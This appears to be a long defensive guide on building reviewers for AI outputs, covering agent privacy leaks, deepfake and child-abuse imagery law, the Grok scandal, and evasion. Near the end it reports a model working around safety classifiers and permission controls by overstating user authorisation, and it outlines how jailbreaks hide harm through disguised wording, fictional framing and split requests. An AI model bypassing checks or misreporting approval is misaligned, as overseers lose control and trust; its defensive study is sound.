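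In a single run, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, revealing protected data in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest, at 94.4%. These rates overstate how often agents leak in normal use, because the researchers wrote instructions that encouraged oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates themselves. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code, so auditing the model alone would miss part of the risk.

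The agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A reviewer that looks only for structured identifiers is therefore checking for the data that agents leak least.

An agent is also more likely to leak private data over a longer job. Staab and colleagues tested six models as agents on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and notes arriving between tasks. The agents avoided a detected leak in 68.1–89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0–52.9% of whole sequences. This is about what one would expect if leaks were independent across tasks, since an agent that is safe in 89.5% of tasks would get through six of them with probability 0.895⁶, or 51%. Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks happened in tasks that the agents completed successfully, so a user may not notice anything wrong.

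Telling the agent to protect privacy barely helped in the three models that Staab and colleagues tested this way. It changed the share of safe tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the share fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their method, PrivacyFlow, requires the agent, before acting, to plan what it will send to whom and work out what each recipient could infer. This cut leaks by 53–80%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash took almost four times as long, and some models completed noticeably less of their work. AI judges scored the results and Gemini models wrote the test material, so the exact figures may favour some systems.

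Privacy and usefulness conflict in other tests too. *CI-Work* (2026) found that workplace agents that passed on more of the information a task needed also tended to leak more private data, with a correlation of about 0.4.

### Locations and identities worked out from clues

A chatbot can work out where some street photos were taken, which the people who post them may not realise. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, without famous landmarks, location data or other direct signs of location. Using a method that lists visual clues and then narrows down the region, Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% within 1 km of the right spot and 58.5% within 25 km, for about 17 cents a photo. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% within 1 km.

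The general scenery mostly revealed the region, and small local details often revealed the neighbourhood. Removing a photo's location data is therefore not enough to protect the person in it. A reviewer that sees only the answer can recognise a precise address, but needs the photo to tell whether it shows a public landmark or somebody's back garden.

Agents can also work out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an agent with web search to identify the users. The agent correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

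These users had never tried to hide, so people who guard their identity should be harder to find. One in ten of the names the agent gave belonged to a bystander, who could face anger meant for someone else. A reviewer should therefore treat a confident guess about who is behind an anonymous account as a disclosure, whether or not it is right. The same goes for guesses about a private person's health, religion or sexuality.

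### Redaction, partial answers and refusal

Redaction replaces a detail with a blank or a label. It works when the rest of the text is useful without the detail, as in a summary of customer complaints. But it removes only what the detector finds, and the gap itself can reveal something. An employer who reads "Ana can't travel because of [medical condition]" learns that she is ill. Staab and colleagues therefore have the agent leave information out entirely when a mask or a general description would give it away, so the message would just say "Ana can't travel."

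A partial answer gives less precise information. In one example, an agent sent a full street address to someone who only needed to confirm a postcode. Oversharing like this accounted for about half of the 200 remaining failures that were classified. The reviewer can ask what the recipient needs the information for and cut the answer down to what that purpose requires.

Without guidance, models are not good at choosing how precisely to give a photo's location. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of four small open models with human judgements about how precise each answer should be. An exact location might suit a photo of a landmark, while a photo of a private home might call for no location at all. Depending on the model, 23.0–43.6% of answers were too precise and 9.1–40.8% too vague.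 Adding a privacy policy to the instructions for a Llama model reduced the overly precise answers from 40.7% to 23.9%, but the overly vague ones rose from 20.6% to 40.7%. The model therefore made slightly more mistakes overall, though an operator who counted only overly precise answers would have seen an improvement.

An AI is right to refuse when the private detail is the whole answer, as when a user asks where a former partner now lives. Even a partial answer could do harm, because a town and the name of a school may be enough to find the house.

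The system can also ask the user before it shares something. This helps with the user's own data, but a user can't consent on behalf of a friend whose diagnosis is in an email. Asking too often defeats the purpose of an agent. With PrivacyFlow, GPT-5.4 asked for confirmation in 89.4% of tasks, and people who face that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

Some systems replace private details with realistic stand-ins before the text reaches the model, then put the real ones back into the reply. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that no known private detail reached the model unprotected in 1,124 test queries. The substitution protects users from the company running the model, but outputs still need review because the real details are back in the text when somebody reads it.

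### Where a ban on personal data would do harm

A rule against personal information would, if applied literally, stop a chatbot from naming the prime minister. Detectors can make a similar mistake. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the Privacy Filter may redact public entities and places when the context is ambiguous. OpenAI has trained an internal version to tell private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence.

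Some information about public officials is still private. Voters have reason to know a mayor's salary, votes and office address, but usually not the mayor's medical history. If a newspaper reports that the mayor secretly lives outside the town, readers need to know which town the mayor lives in, but not the house number.

People also search for their own data, often because they are afraid of someone. A woman who has left a violent partner may ask which websites show her new address. Refusing to answer leaves her exposed, but her ex-partner could ask the same question while posing as her. One solution is to ask her for the address and return only the pages that show it, with instructions for getting it removed. Someone who doesn't already have the address can't use that search to find it. General advice on removing personal data needs no proof of identity.

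Journalists and researchers sometimes need to compile details about people, as doxxers do. To show that the Iranian operators had invented seven journalists, someone had to collect the journalists' names, articles and accounts and look for real people behind them. A ban on compiling profiles would have protected the operators. Tenants who want to know who owns their building and patients checking whether a surgeon has a licence also need details about a specific person.

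When a user says they are a journalist, the reviewer usually can't verify it, but can check whether each detail in the output supports a claim of public interest. For example, payments from a contractor to the mayor support such a claim, but the name of the school the mayor's children attend does not. An output that contains only details that support the claim is acceptable even if the user lied about their job.

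The same test protects people who criticise those in power. Suppose an anonymous resident posts the mayor's expenses online, and someone asks an agent to find out who posted them. The spending is the public's business, but people don't need the resident's name to understand it, and revealing the name could get the resident fired. The reviewer should therefore withhold it.

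## Checking for sexual images of real people

A sexual deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording, made with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. A privacy check looks for true details about a person, so it will miss a fake nude of a colleague, which contains none. The picture can still reach her employer and family, some of whom won't know it is fake. Sexual deepfakes take little effort to make. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes "nudifiers", services that make people in photographs appear naked. The user needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and the first few pictures are free.

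### Four questions about a picture

1. Does the picture show an identifiable person?
2. Is it intimate or sexual?
3. Has the person consented to this picture?
4. Could anyone in it be under 18?

This rule covers only intimate or sexual pictures, though the rules on harassment and impersonation may still apply to others. If anyone in a sexual picture might be a child, the reviewer withholds it without checking who that person is, because no identity or permission could make it acceptable. A sexual picture of an identifiable adult needs proof of consent. Each operator can decide whether to allow sexual pictures of invented adults.

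| Question | How a system checks | What it misses | What it flags wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable person? | Looks for a name in the prompt or a photo among the uploads; compares faces with a gallery | Private people outside the gallery; people whom friends would know by a tattoo or a room | Look-alikes; AI-made portraits that pass for photographs |
| Intimate or sexual? | Runs a nudity classifier on the result; compares the result with the upload | Sexual poses with clothes on | Medical pictures, breastfeeding, classical paintings |
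| Consent? | Looks for a record that links the person to this use | Pressure behind the permission; forged papers | People who agreed but have no record |
| Under 18? | Estimates age from the face and body; searches the conversation for ages and schools | Teenagers who look older | Adults who look young |

An uploaded photograph is usually the best evidence that a person is real. A general image editor should assume that anyone in a photograph exists, because wrongly refusing to undress a fictional person does little harm. Without an upload, the system can compare the generated face with a gallery of known people. Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two faces as the same person if the lists are similar enough. Accepting looser matches catches more altered versions of a celebrity's face, but also flags more strangers who look similar. The software can't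 recognise anyone outside the gallery, so it protects actors and politicians but not a user's classmates. Expanding the gallery to include everyone would threaten people's privacy.

Comparing the output with the photograph the user uploaded doesn't require a gallery of known faces. If the faces match, the output shows the person in the photograph, even if nobody knows who that is. A failed match is less conclusive, because the generator may have changed the face but kept a recognisable tattoo.

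The reviewer also shouldn't pass a picture just because the body in it is invented. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make such material. It treats a depiction as realistic if the face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is absurd or the body looks nothing like the person's own. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies.

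### What counts as intimate

The definition behind a nudity classifier's label determines what it flags. OpenAI's moderation category for sexual content, which applies to images, covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement". A fake nude of a colleague in a neutral pose might not fit that description, although it would humiliate her just as much. The EU rule is easier to apply because it depends on what is visible: genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks or female breasts, or sexually explicit activity.

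A reviewer checking an edited photograph also needs to see the original. The EU ban covers an edit that removes a swimsuit, but not one that leaves the exposure and sexual activity unchanged, such as brightening an existing nude or changing its background. A classifier given only the edited picture would score it as a nude in either case.

A definition based on bare skin misses some exposure that people experience as a violation. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a test, published by the *Guardian* in October, that used an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab when asked. Google's Gemini refused, then uncovered her hair when the reporter asked it to make her look more "western". ChatGPT and Grok both declined to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's explanation was that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, while taking off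 a dress exposes the body.

The test used only a few pictures, so it doesn't show how often the assistants do this. But the EU definition draws the line in the same place, and a nudity classifier can't enforce a different one. An operator who considers forced unveiling abusive needs a separate rule, probably under harassment, with an exception for people editing pictures of themselves.

When Grok refused, it also offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear. If the woman were real, that would still be a sexualised picture she hadn't agreed to, though probably outside the EU ban. The reviewer therefore has to judge any alternative a model offers as carefully as the picture it refused to make.

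### Why a picture can't show consent

An image can't prove that the person in it consented, because a generator can add a smile or a relaxed pose to anyone. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, points out that publishing a photograph is not consent to a sexual picture made from it, and that a "fictional" label doesn't supply consent either. People who know a woman can still recognise her in a fake nude labelled "AI-generated".

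The EU legal text that Jarovsky quotes requires free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent to the particular generation or manipulation. On an ordinary reading, consent isn't free if a boyfriend obtained it by threats, and consent to one picture doesn't cover a video. A person who doesn't know what the tool will produce can't give informed consent, and silence or a joking reply in a chat is neither unambiguous nor explicit.

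The regulation requires systems intended to make intimate material to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A tick box can't do this. A stronger process would contact the depicted person directly, check their identity, compare a live selfie with the uploaded photograph, and show them what the tool will make. Comparing two pictures of one person is easier than searching a gallery for a stranger, but it can still fail with siblings who look alike, and it can't detect an abusive partner pressuring the person off camera. The service would also hold identity documents alongside sexual images, and their theft could seriously harm its customers.

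For most image generators, it is simpler to refuse all realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people. This stops some adults from making pictures of themselves, but the operator doesn't have to judge anyone's proof. Medical tools need different rules. The European Union allows anatomical simulations and mammograms with the patient's consent, and diagnosis and treatment when a patient can't consent, such as in an emergency. A hospital should run such a tool as a separate service for its staff, so that a public chatbot never has to verify that a user is a doctor.

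### When the person might be a child

Software that estimates age is often wrong by a few years, which matters most for teenagers. Suppose its errors follow a normal distribution centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. The probability that it puts a person of age *a* at or above a cut-off *t* is

1 − Φ((*t* − *a*)/3)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a cut-off of 18, a 16-year-old would pass as an adult about 25% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 25 would reduce that to about 0.1%, but the system would then treat 84% of 22-year-olds as possible children.

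In a service that already blocks sexual pictures of all real people, the higher cut-off makes little difference, because the service would block the adults' pictures anyway. But the cut-off would block many of the sexual pictures of invented adults that another service allows. An invented person has no true age, so the reviewer has to rely on appearance and the conversation. If the prompt gives an age under 18, the reviewer withholds the picture however adult the person looks. A stated age of 25 shouldn't outweigh a childlike appearance, since a user can type any number.

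A sexual image of a child is not excused because the child is fictional. INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that AI can produce realistic sexual imagery of fictional children as well as alter photographs of real ones. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. The EU ban includes wholly synthetic material.

Suspected material of this kind needs its own legal procedure because ordinary review steps can themselves be crimes. Most countries forbid people to possess or share it, and many make no general exception for a company's moderators. A reviewer who pastes the picture into a support ticket or emails it to a colleague may be distributing it. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known abuse material to its moderation service, and not to send suspected material to its general moderation model. Approved organisations can use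 a separate classifier for such images, but developers have to build a separate step for it because it doesn't run as part of an ordinary model request.

A lawyer should help write the procedure before the service launches. At a minimum, the system should automatically block delivery, restrict access to the file, and alert a designated person who knows what the law requires the company to keep and report. In the United States, online providers report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. INHOPE's 58 hotlines, on five continents, assess reports and help get material removed. In the EU, a temporary framework lets online services voluntarily detect, report and remove abuse material until April 3, 2028, while lawmakers negotiate a permanent one.

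The same laws limit testing. A designer would normally collect a few hundred harmful outputs and see how many the reviewer catches, but nobody may freely collect or generate these. The EU regulation allows tests of a system's compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a "without right" defence. A company without clear authorisation can test the parts separately. It can run a nudity classifier on pictures of consenting adults, run an age estimator on ordinary clothed photographs, and send text prompts to the prompt check with the generator switched off. These tests provide weaker evidence than a test of the whole system, because a nudity classifier that does well on adults may do worse on children.

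### How the checks on Grok failed

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok. Grok is built into the social network X, so anyone there could find a photo and ask for changes in a few words. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that users turned ordinary photos posted online into sexualised pictures of women, celebrities and politicians, and reportedly of minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, adds that users edited photos to undress children, and that some pictures showed them suffering physical harm.

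The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images on January 5 and 6, or about 140 an hour, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Vergnolle links to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X. The first count covers two days and people of all ages, and the second covers only children, so they can't be added or compared. Neither includes requests that Grok refused, so they don't give a detection rate for its safeguards.

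A reviewer could easily have seen that these pictures should be stopped. The user supplied a photograph, which suggested that the person was real, and asked Grok to remove the person's clothes, which made the result intimate. Grok had no record that the person had consented.

In January xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation, but the measures on X did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to a *Politico* report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The pictures may have been older than the restrictions,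 but xAI had not removed them. An operator who adds a check should list every route to the same model, including its apps, website and programming interface, and test the check on each one.

A spokesperson for the European Commission called the content "appalling" and "clearly illegal", and in January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. SpaceX, whose AI division now includes Grok, estimated in a filing for its stock market listing that its legal risks from the chatbot exceeded €460 million. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several British police investigations of Grok images stalled because officers couldn't identify suspects, get information from X or pursue people overseas. An operator can make such cases easier to investigate by keeping a secure record of which account requested a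 blocked picture, for as long as the law allows.

The scandal also led lawmakers, under pressure from 57 members of the European Parliament, to reach a political deal on March 11, 2026 to ban nudification systems. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Commission could act against Grok under the Digital Services Act because it was part of a large platform, but that the act doesn't reach many stand-alone nudification apps. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more AI regulation or better enforcement of its existing rules. The Grok case gives some support to both answers, since existing law covered X but hadn't prevented the images.

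### What the law requires

The EU ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers companies that provide an AI system intended to make non-consensual intimate material or child abuse material. It also covers companies whose system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification. The ban therefore covers general chatbots and image generators as well as nudifiers. People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it in order to make such material, so generating a nude by accident doesn't break it.

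The regulation gives examples of safeguards at each stage:

- before release: removing unsuitable training data and teaching the model to refuse
- during a request: checks on the prompt, controls on the output, and classifiers that filter content
- afterwards: detecting abuse, limiting use, and handling notices from people who report a picture

A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including ways around the safeguards. If someone bypasses an output reviewer, the provider must therefore fix the flaw and record the fix, even if the reviewer passed every test before launch.

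Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and that individuals can complain to them or go to court. Germany's authority, the Federal Network Agency, has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to a report that Köver cites. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcement.

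British and American laws intervene at different points.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 5, as amended in 2026 | Sexual Offences Act 2003, sections 66I–66L | Take It Down Act (2025) |
| Main target | Providing systems without adequate safeguards, or using AI to make the material | Making or supplying generators of fake intimate images | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones |
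| Deadline for platforms to remove images | No fixed one | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Main consequence for a reviewer | Must prevent the output and show that the safeguards work | A tool's purpose and supply can themselves be criminal | Needs a fast process for removal requests |

The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on October 15, gives British police guidance on these offences. The American removal deadline starts with a valid request from the person depicted or someone acting for them, and it applies to platforms where users post content. A company that both generates and publishes images, as X does, therefore needs both an output review and a removal team. The two should share information, because a valid removal request about an AI image shows reviewers what kind of output they missed.

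### Whether the EU standard is too vague

The EU rule uses the words "reasonable" and "adequate" but sets no maximum error rate, so a provider can't tell from it how good its safeguards have to be. Almost any image generator might produce a forbidden picture if enough people try. A cautious company may therefore block swimwear and medical images that the law allows, while a careless one can call a weak filter reasonable.

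The regulation's introductory text addresses part of this objection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and can be shown to prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment takes into account known and foreseeable misuse, including bypasses that need no significant technical change. What is reasonable also depends on the system and how the provider distributes it. Nominal safeguards are therefore not enough, and a provider without test results will struggle to defend itself.

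It doesn't settle cases in the middle. In OpenAI's tests of its Sunburst image model, 99.5% of sexual prompts ended in either a safe picture or a block. If a smaller company reached 97% on similar prompts, it would let through six times as many unsafe pictures, and a court couldn't tell from the phrase "sufficiently reduce" whether that is acceptable. The two companies would probably use different prompts, so the percentages might not be comparable. Köver also notes that users can get around the prompt blocks at OpenAI and Google, which the law would probably count among the better safeguards.

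On the day the ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies. Anyone can comment on them until January 8, 2027, so companies must follow the ban before the guidance is final. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by keeping dated test results, comparing them with published ones, and recording how quickly it fixed each bypass. Those records would support its case under almost any reading of "adequate".

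Developers of downloadable models worry more about being liable for what strangers do with them. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but wanted it to leave legitimate uses alone. The group also warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The final rules partly address this concern. If someone deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model, the law treats the result as a new system for which that person is responsible. This is fair to a developer who included real safeguards, but it doesn't help a victim if nobody can find the person who removed them.

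### Tools that have no real review

Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban took effect. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the sites attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main protection appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirm they have consent.

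Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated portrait, so that no real person would be harmed. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight started to undress it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The test can't prove that the sites would do the same to a real person, since a site could in theory recognise that the woman didn't exist, but nothing suggests that any of them checked. To find out, Mantzarlis proposes either giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads or creating a legal route for testing with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

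Shultz, Heumann and colleagues looked for the results of such tools among politicians in an October 2026 audit, *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or secretly taken photographs. They found 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

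| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images still online | 8 |
| A page that puts a link to a nudifier beside the member's portrait or biography | 22 |
| A page under the member's name, raw material, or a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search result whose content has gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result for a website that has since lost its domain | 26 |

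The rows add up to more than 50 because some members appear in several. The researchers confirmed live images of eight of the 50 politicians, all women. Some of the other results may be spam that used a politician's name to attract visitors, so the headline figure isn't a count of politicians with deepfakes online. Searching by name also misses pictures posted without one, so the true number could be higher. Even a page with no picture can do harm if it puts a nudifier next to a woman's official portrait, because it prompts visitors to use the tool on her photo.

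In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized the domain names of 12 deepfake sites with AI-generated videos of more than 1,200 people (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). Many of the people were celebrities, but Bragg also knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes. He said his office would watch for attempts to revive the sites under new names. Two weeks later, Shultz and colleagues found that Google searches for the names of ten MEPs still returned results from domains that New York prosecutors had seized.

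Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore websites. That is plausible, but their audit can't measure the share because they searched only sites already known for such material, not the large platforms. Counting visits to nudifiers can't measure it either, since the number of pictures made may vary widely between visitors. Grok users made thousands of sexual images in two days with a mainstream product, so better review at large companies could still prevent a great deal of harm, though not on sites whose owners want to sell the pictures.

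Other companies can make those sites harder to find and run. At least two of the sites in the December test sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which Alibaba offers for download. The sites also relied on services from Google and Cloudflare. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to have a duty to check whom they serve. The European Commission has started by asking Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudifiers away from users. These measures don't remove a model from someone's computer, but they could stop a schoolchild who would never install one from finding an app that does the same thing.

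## Evasion: outputs that teach it and outputs that use it

Suppose the maker of a nudifier app asks a chatbot to rewrite the app's description so that an app store's moderators won't realise what the app does. The new description would help the app reach schoolchildren's phones, even though it contains no sexual picture and names no victim. The reviewer needs a rule against outputs that help someone avoid detection.

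Other outputs are harmful in themselves but take a form that hides the harm from the reviewer. Adding a rule won't help, because the checklist already forbids the content and the reviewer failed to recognise it.

### Help with avoiding detection

Of the five published lists compared earlier, only Anthropic's policy has a category for evasion, so a designer who starts from one of the other four has to write a rule for it. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 cover only some kinds of evasion, such as hiding from security software and tampering with logs.

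| What the output helps someone avoid | Usually safe to deliver | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Security software | An explanation of why scanners miss some malicious programs | A malicious program altered until a particular scanner passes it |
| Identity checks | Advice for a customer whose genuine passport a bank has rejected | A false identity prepared for that bank's check |
| Content moderation | An appeal against a mistaken removal | A threat reworded so that a platform's filter won't recognise it |
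| Investigators | An explanation of which records the police can request from a phone company | A plan for destroying the records of a break-in |

The uplift test works here much as it does for phishing. *CyberDualEval* (2026) scores cyber tasks by how far a correct, minimal answer would take an attacker towards a usable weapon. An answer about a severe flaw can score low if most of the work remains. Level 3 on its scale is a general, reusable means of exploitation that doesn't yet complete the attack. By the same reasoning, an explanation of why scanners miss things leaves a criminal nearly all the work to do, while a finished program that already gets past the scanner leaves almost none.

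The baseline is harder to establish for evasion than for most subjects because defenders keep updating their checks. A method described on a public forum may have stopped working months ago, so an output may still add something even if the method is already public. An AI agent that tests each version against the check and revises the ones that fail would give the attacker what they need, a version that works today, even if every idea it used was old.

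Severity depends on what the check protects. Someone who gets past a bank's identity check can empty a stranger's account, whereas a newspaper loses only a little data when a reader bypasses its registration page.

### Privacy, censorship and the study of defences

Privacy advice also helps people avoid being watched. A user may want to block ad tracking or encrypt a phone before a trip. The reviewer can ask who would lose protection if the advice worked. Other people are usually no worse off when a user encrypts their own phone, but an intruder who deletes a company's logs destroys the evidence it needs to find out what happened.

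Getting around censorship is harder to classify, because a government that blocks a news site will say it is protecting the public. General advice on reaching a blocked site adds little to the baseline, and a reader of foreign news doesn't defraud or threaten anyone. Allowing such advice by default is reasonable, but in some countries it may expose the user or the operator to prosecution. The operator should settle this in the written rule, because a reviewer can't settle it from a single answer.

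When a request is for help getting a post past a platform's filter, reviewers should also ask whether a moderator who fully understood the post would accept it. An AI can help a nurse reword advice on breast examination that keeps getting removed, because the filter has wrongly flagged a harmless post. The nudifier's description fails the test because a moderator who understood it would reject the app.

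People who study defences have to describe weaknesses, and some descriptions can be used as instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggests considering whether a publication documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. It lists aggregate results, broad attack categories and sanitised examples among the things researchers may publish. For example, a report that a scanner missed 12 of 100 malicious programs documents a weakness, but attaching those programs would give attackers working tools.

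According to the same benchmark, researchers should consider whether anyone can repair the weakness. A company can patch a model it hosts, but nobody can patch every downloaded copy of an open model, so details about open models may stay useful to attackers for much longer. Researchers can also report a working bypass privately, for example through Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which accepts reports of universal jailbreaks. A reviewer can therefore allow help with writing a bypass report without allowing a collection of ready-to-use prompts.

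### How a harmful output hides

Users hide misuse in a few broad ways. They can disguise the wording so that it looks meaningless or innocent to a reviewer. They can keep the words readable but invent a story, role or emergency that seems to excuse them. They can also divide the harm among many turns or accounts, so that no single output contains enough of it to break a rule.

These methods usually begin in the prompt, but the disguise can carry over into the answer. A user may want a disguised answer because the reviewer reads answers as well as prompts. The user can restore the meaning after the answer passes the check.

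Companies sell detectors built to recognise such attacks. Waibl and colleagues tested dedicated detectors and general language models in the jailbreak half of BELLS-O. They applied 13 jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, producing 6,406 test prompts, and also used three other collections of jailbreaks. A harmless question phrased as a jailbreak still counted as harmless, so a system could do well only by working out what the user wanted.

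On these oddly written but harmless prompts, dedicated detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models. The table shows average results for one dedicated detector, Lakera Guard, and several general models.

| System | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
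| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% |
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% |

Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate because it flags nearly everything that looks like a jailbreak. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of this kind, it would flag about 95 of the harmful ones and 82 of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 would flag about 91 and 16, so a prompt it flags is much more likely to be harmful. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the dedicated systems react to the form of an attack rather than to harmful intent.

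Newer and larger general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms. In five of six comparisons within a model family, the newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless prompts, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. Upgrading the reviewer's model therefore may not reduce the number of attacks it misses.

A reviewer should judge an output by its meaning and treat an odd form only as a reason to look more closely. People write oddly for many innocent reasons, including puzzles, word games and poor spelling. But the reviewer has to be able to read the output first. One technique for disguising text had a median detection rate of 11.6%, and 17 of the 19 systems tested on it caught less than half of the harmful prompts. The median was 10.1% for general models and 43.1% for dedicated detectors. The other two systems caught more of the harmful prompts but also flagged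 most of the harmless ones in the same form.

If a reviewer can't work out what an output means, it should return "unreadable" instead of "safe". The operator can then withhold the output and offer the answer in plain text, which inconveniences an honest user very little.

The form of a message is better evidence in prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will read. A hidden instruction to the AI is suspicious whatever it asks for. Dedicated detectors did best on these attacks. One of them, PIGuard, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. Part of the difference may be because Waibl and colleagues asked the general models to look for harm, not injection.

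All these jailbreak figures come from running each system once to check prompts. The test left out attacks spread over several turns and attacks on AI agents. A reviewer of finished outputs may do better because it can see the harmful content, or worse if that content is disguised and the reviewer can't see the prompt that explains how to decode it.

### Reading through the disguise

The reviewer's first defence is to restate the output in plain language, as its eventual reader would understand it, and apply the rules to that version. The log should keep both versions, because a language model can restate a text wrongly and invent a threat. A person who checks the flag can then see whether the harm was in the original output or only in the plain-language version.

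Another way is to examine the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer, as the probe of Cunningham and colleagues does. Fable 5's cyber safeguards start with a similar check, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A model generally can't answer a disguised request without working out what it means, so its internal activity may reveal a subject that neither the prompt nor the answer names. Only the company running the model, or someone with a downloaded copy, can use this method.

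Reading the prompt and output together helps when the prompt contains the key to a code, as in the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers that renamed dangerous chemicals. It also helps with fictional settings, although the reviewer should then judge what is left without the story. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a retired thief teaches an apprentice to empty bank accounts. The reviewer can imagine the scene without its names and dialogue. It is just a story if only the thief's nerves and the apprentice's greed remain, but if there is still a procedure that would work on a real bank, the output contains usable instructions.

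The reviewer also shouldn't rely on the model's own judgement of the setting. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A reviewer that sees the model's reasoning as well as its answer may accept a false claim for the same reason the model did.

A model sometimes gets around a check without being asked to. In internal monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic attributes these cases to the model trying to finish the user's task. An agent's statement that the user approved an action is therefore poor evidence of approval, and the reviewer should check the user's own messages.

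When users divide a harmful task, the reviewer has to judge what they have obtained in total. The reviewer can keep a short record of what each conversation has supplied and compare it with the rules after every answer. This takes less work than rereading everything, but the record can leave out a detail that becomes important later. Linking several accounts is even less certain. Shared payment details or devices may belong to one person, a family or a school, so an operator should have a person check such a link before using it to suspend anyone.

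### Grading a failure

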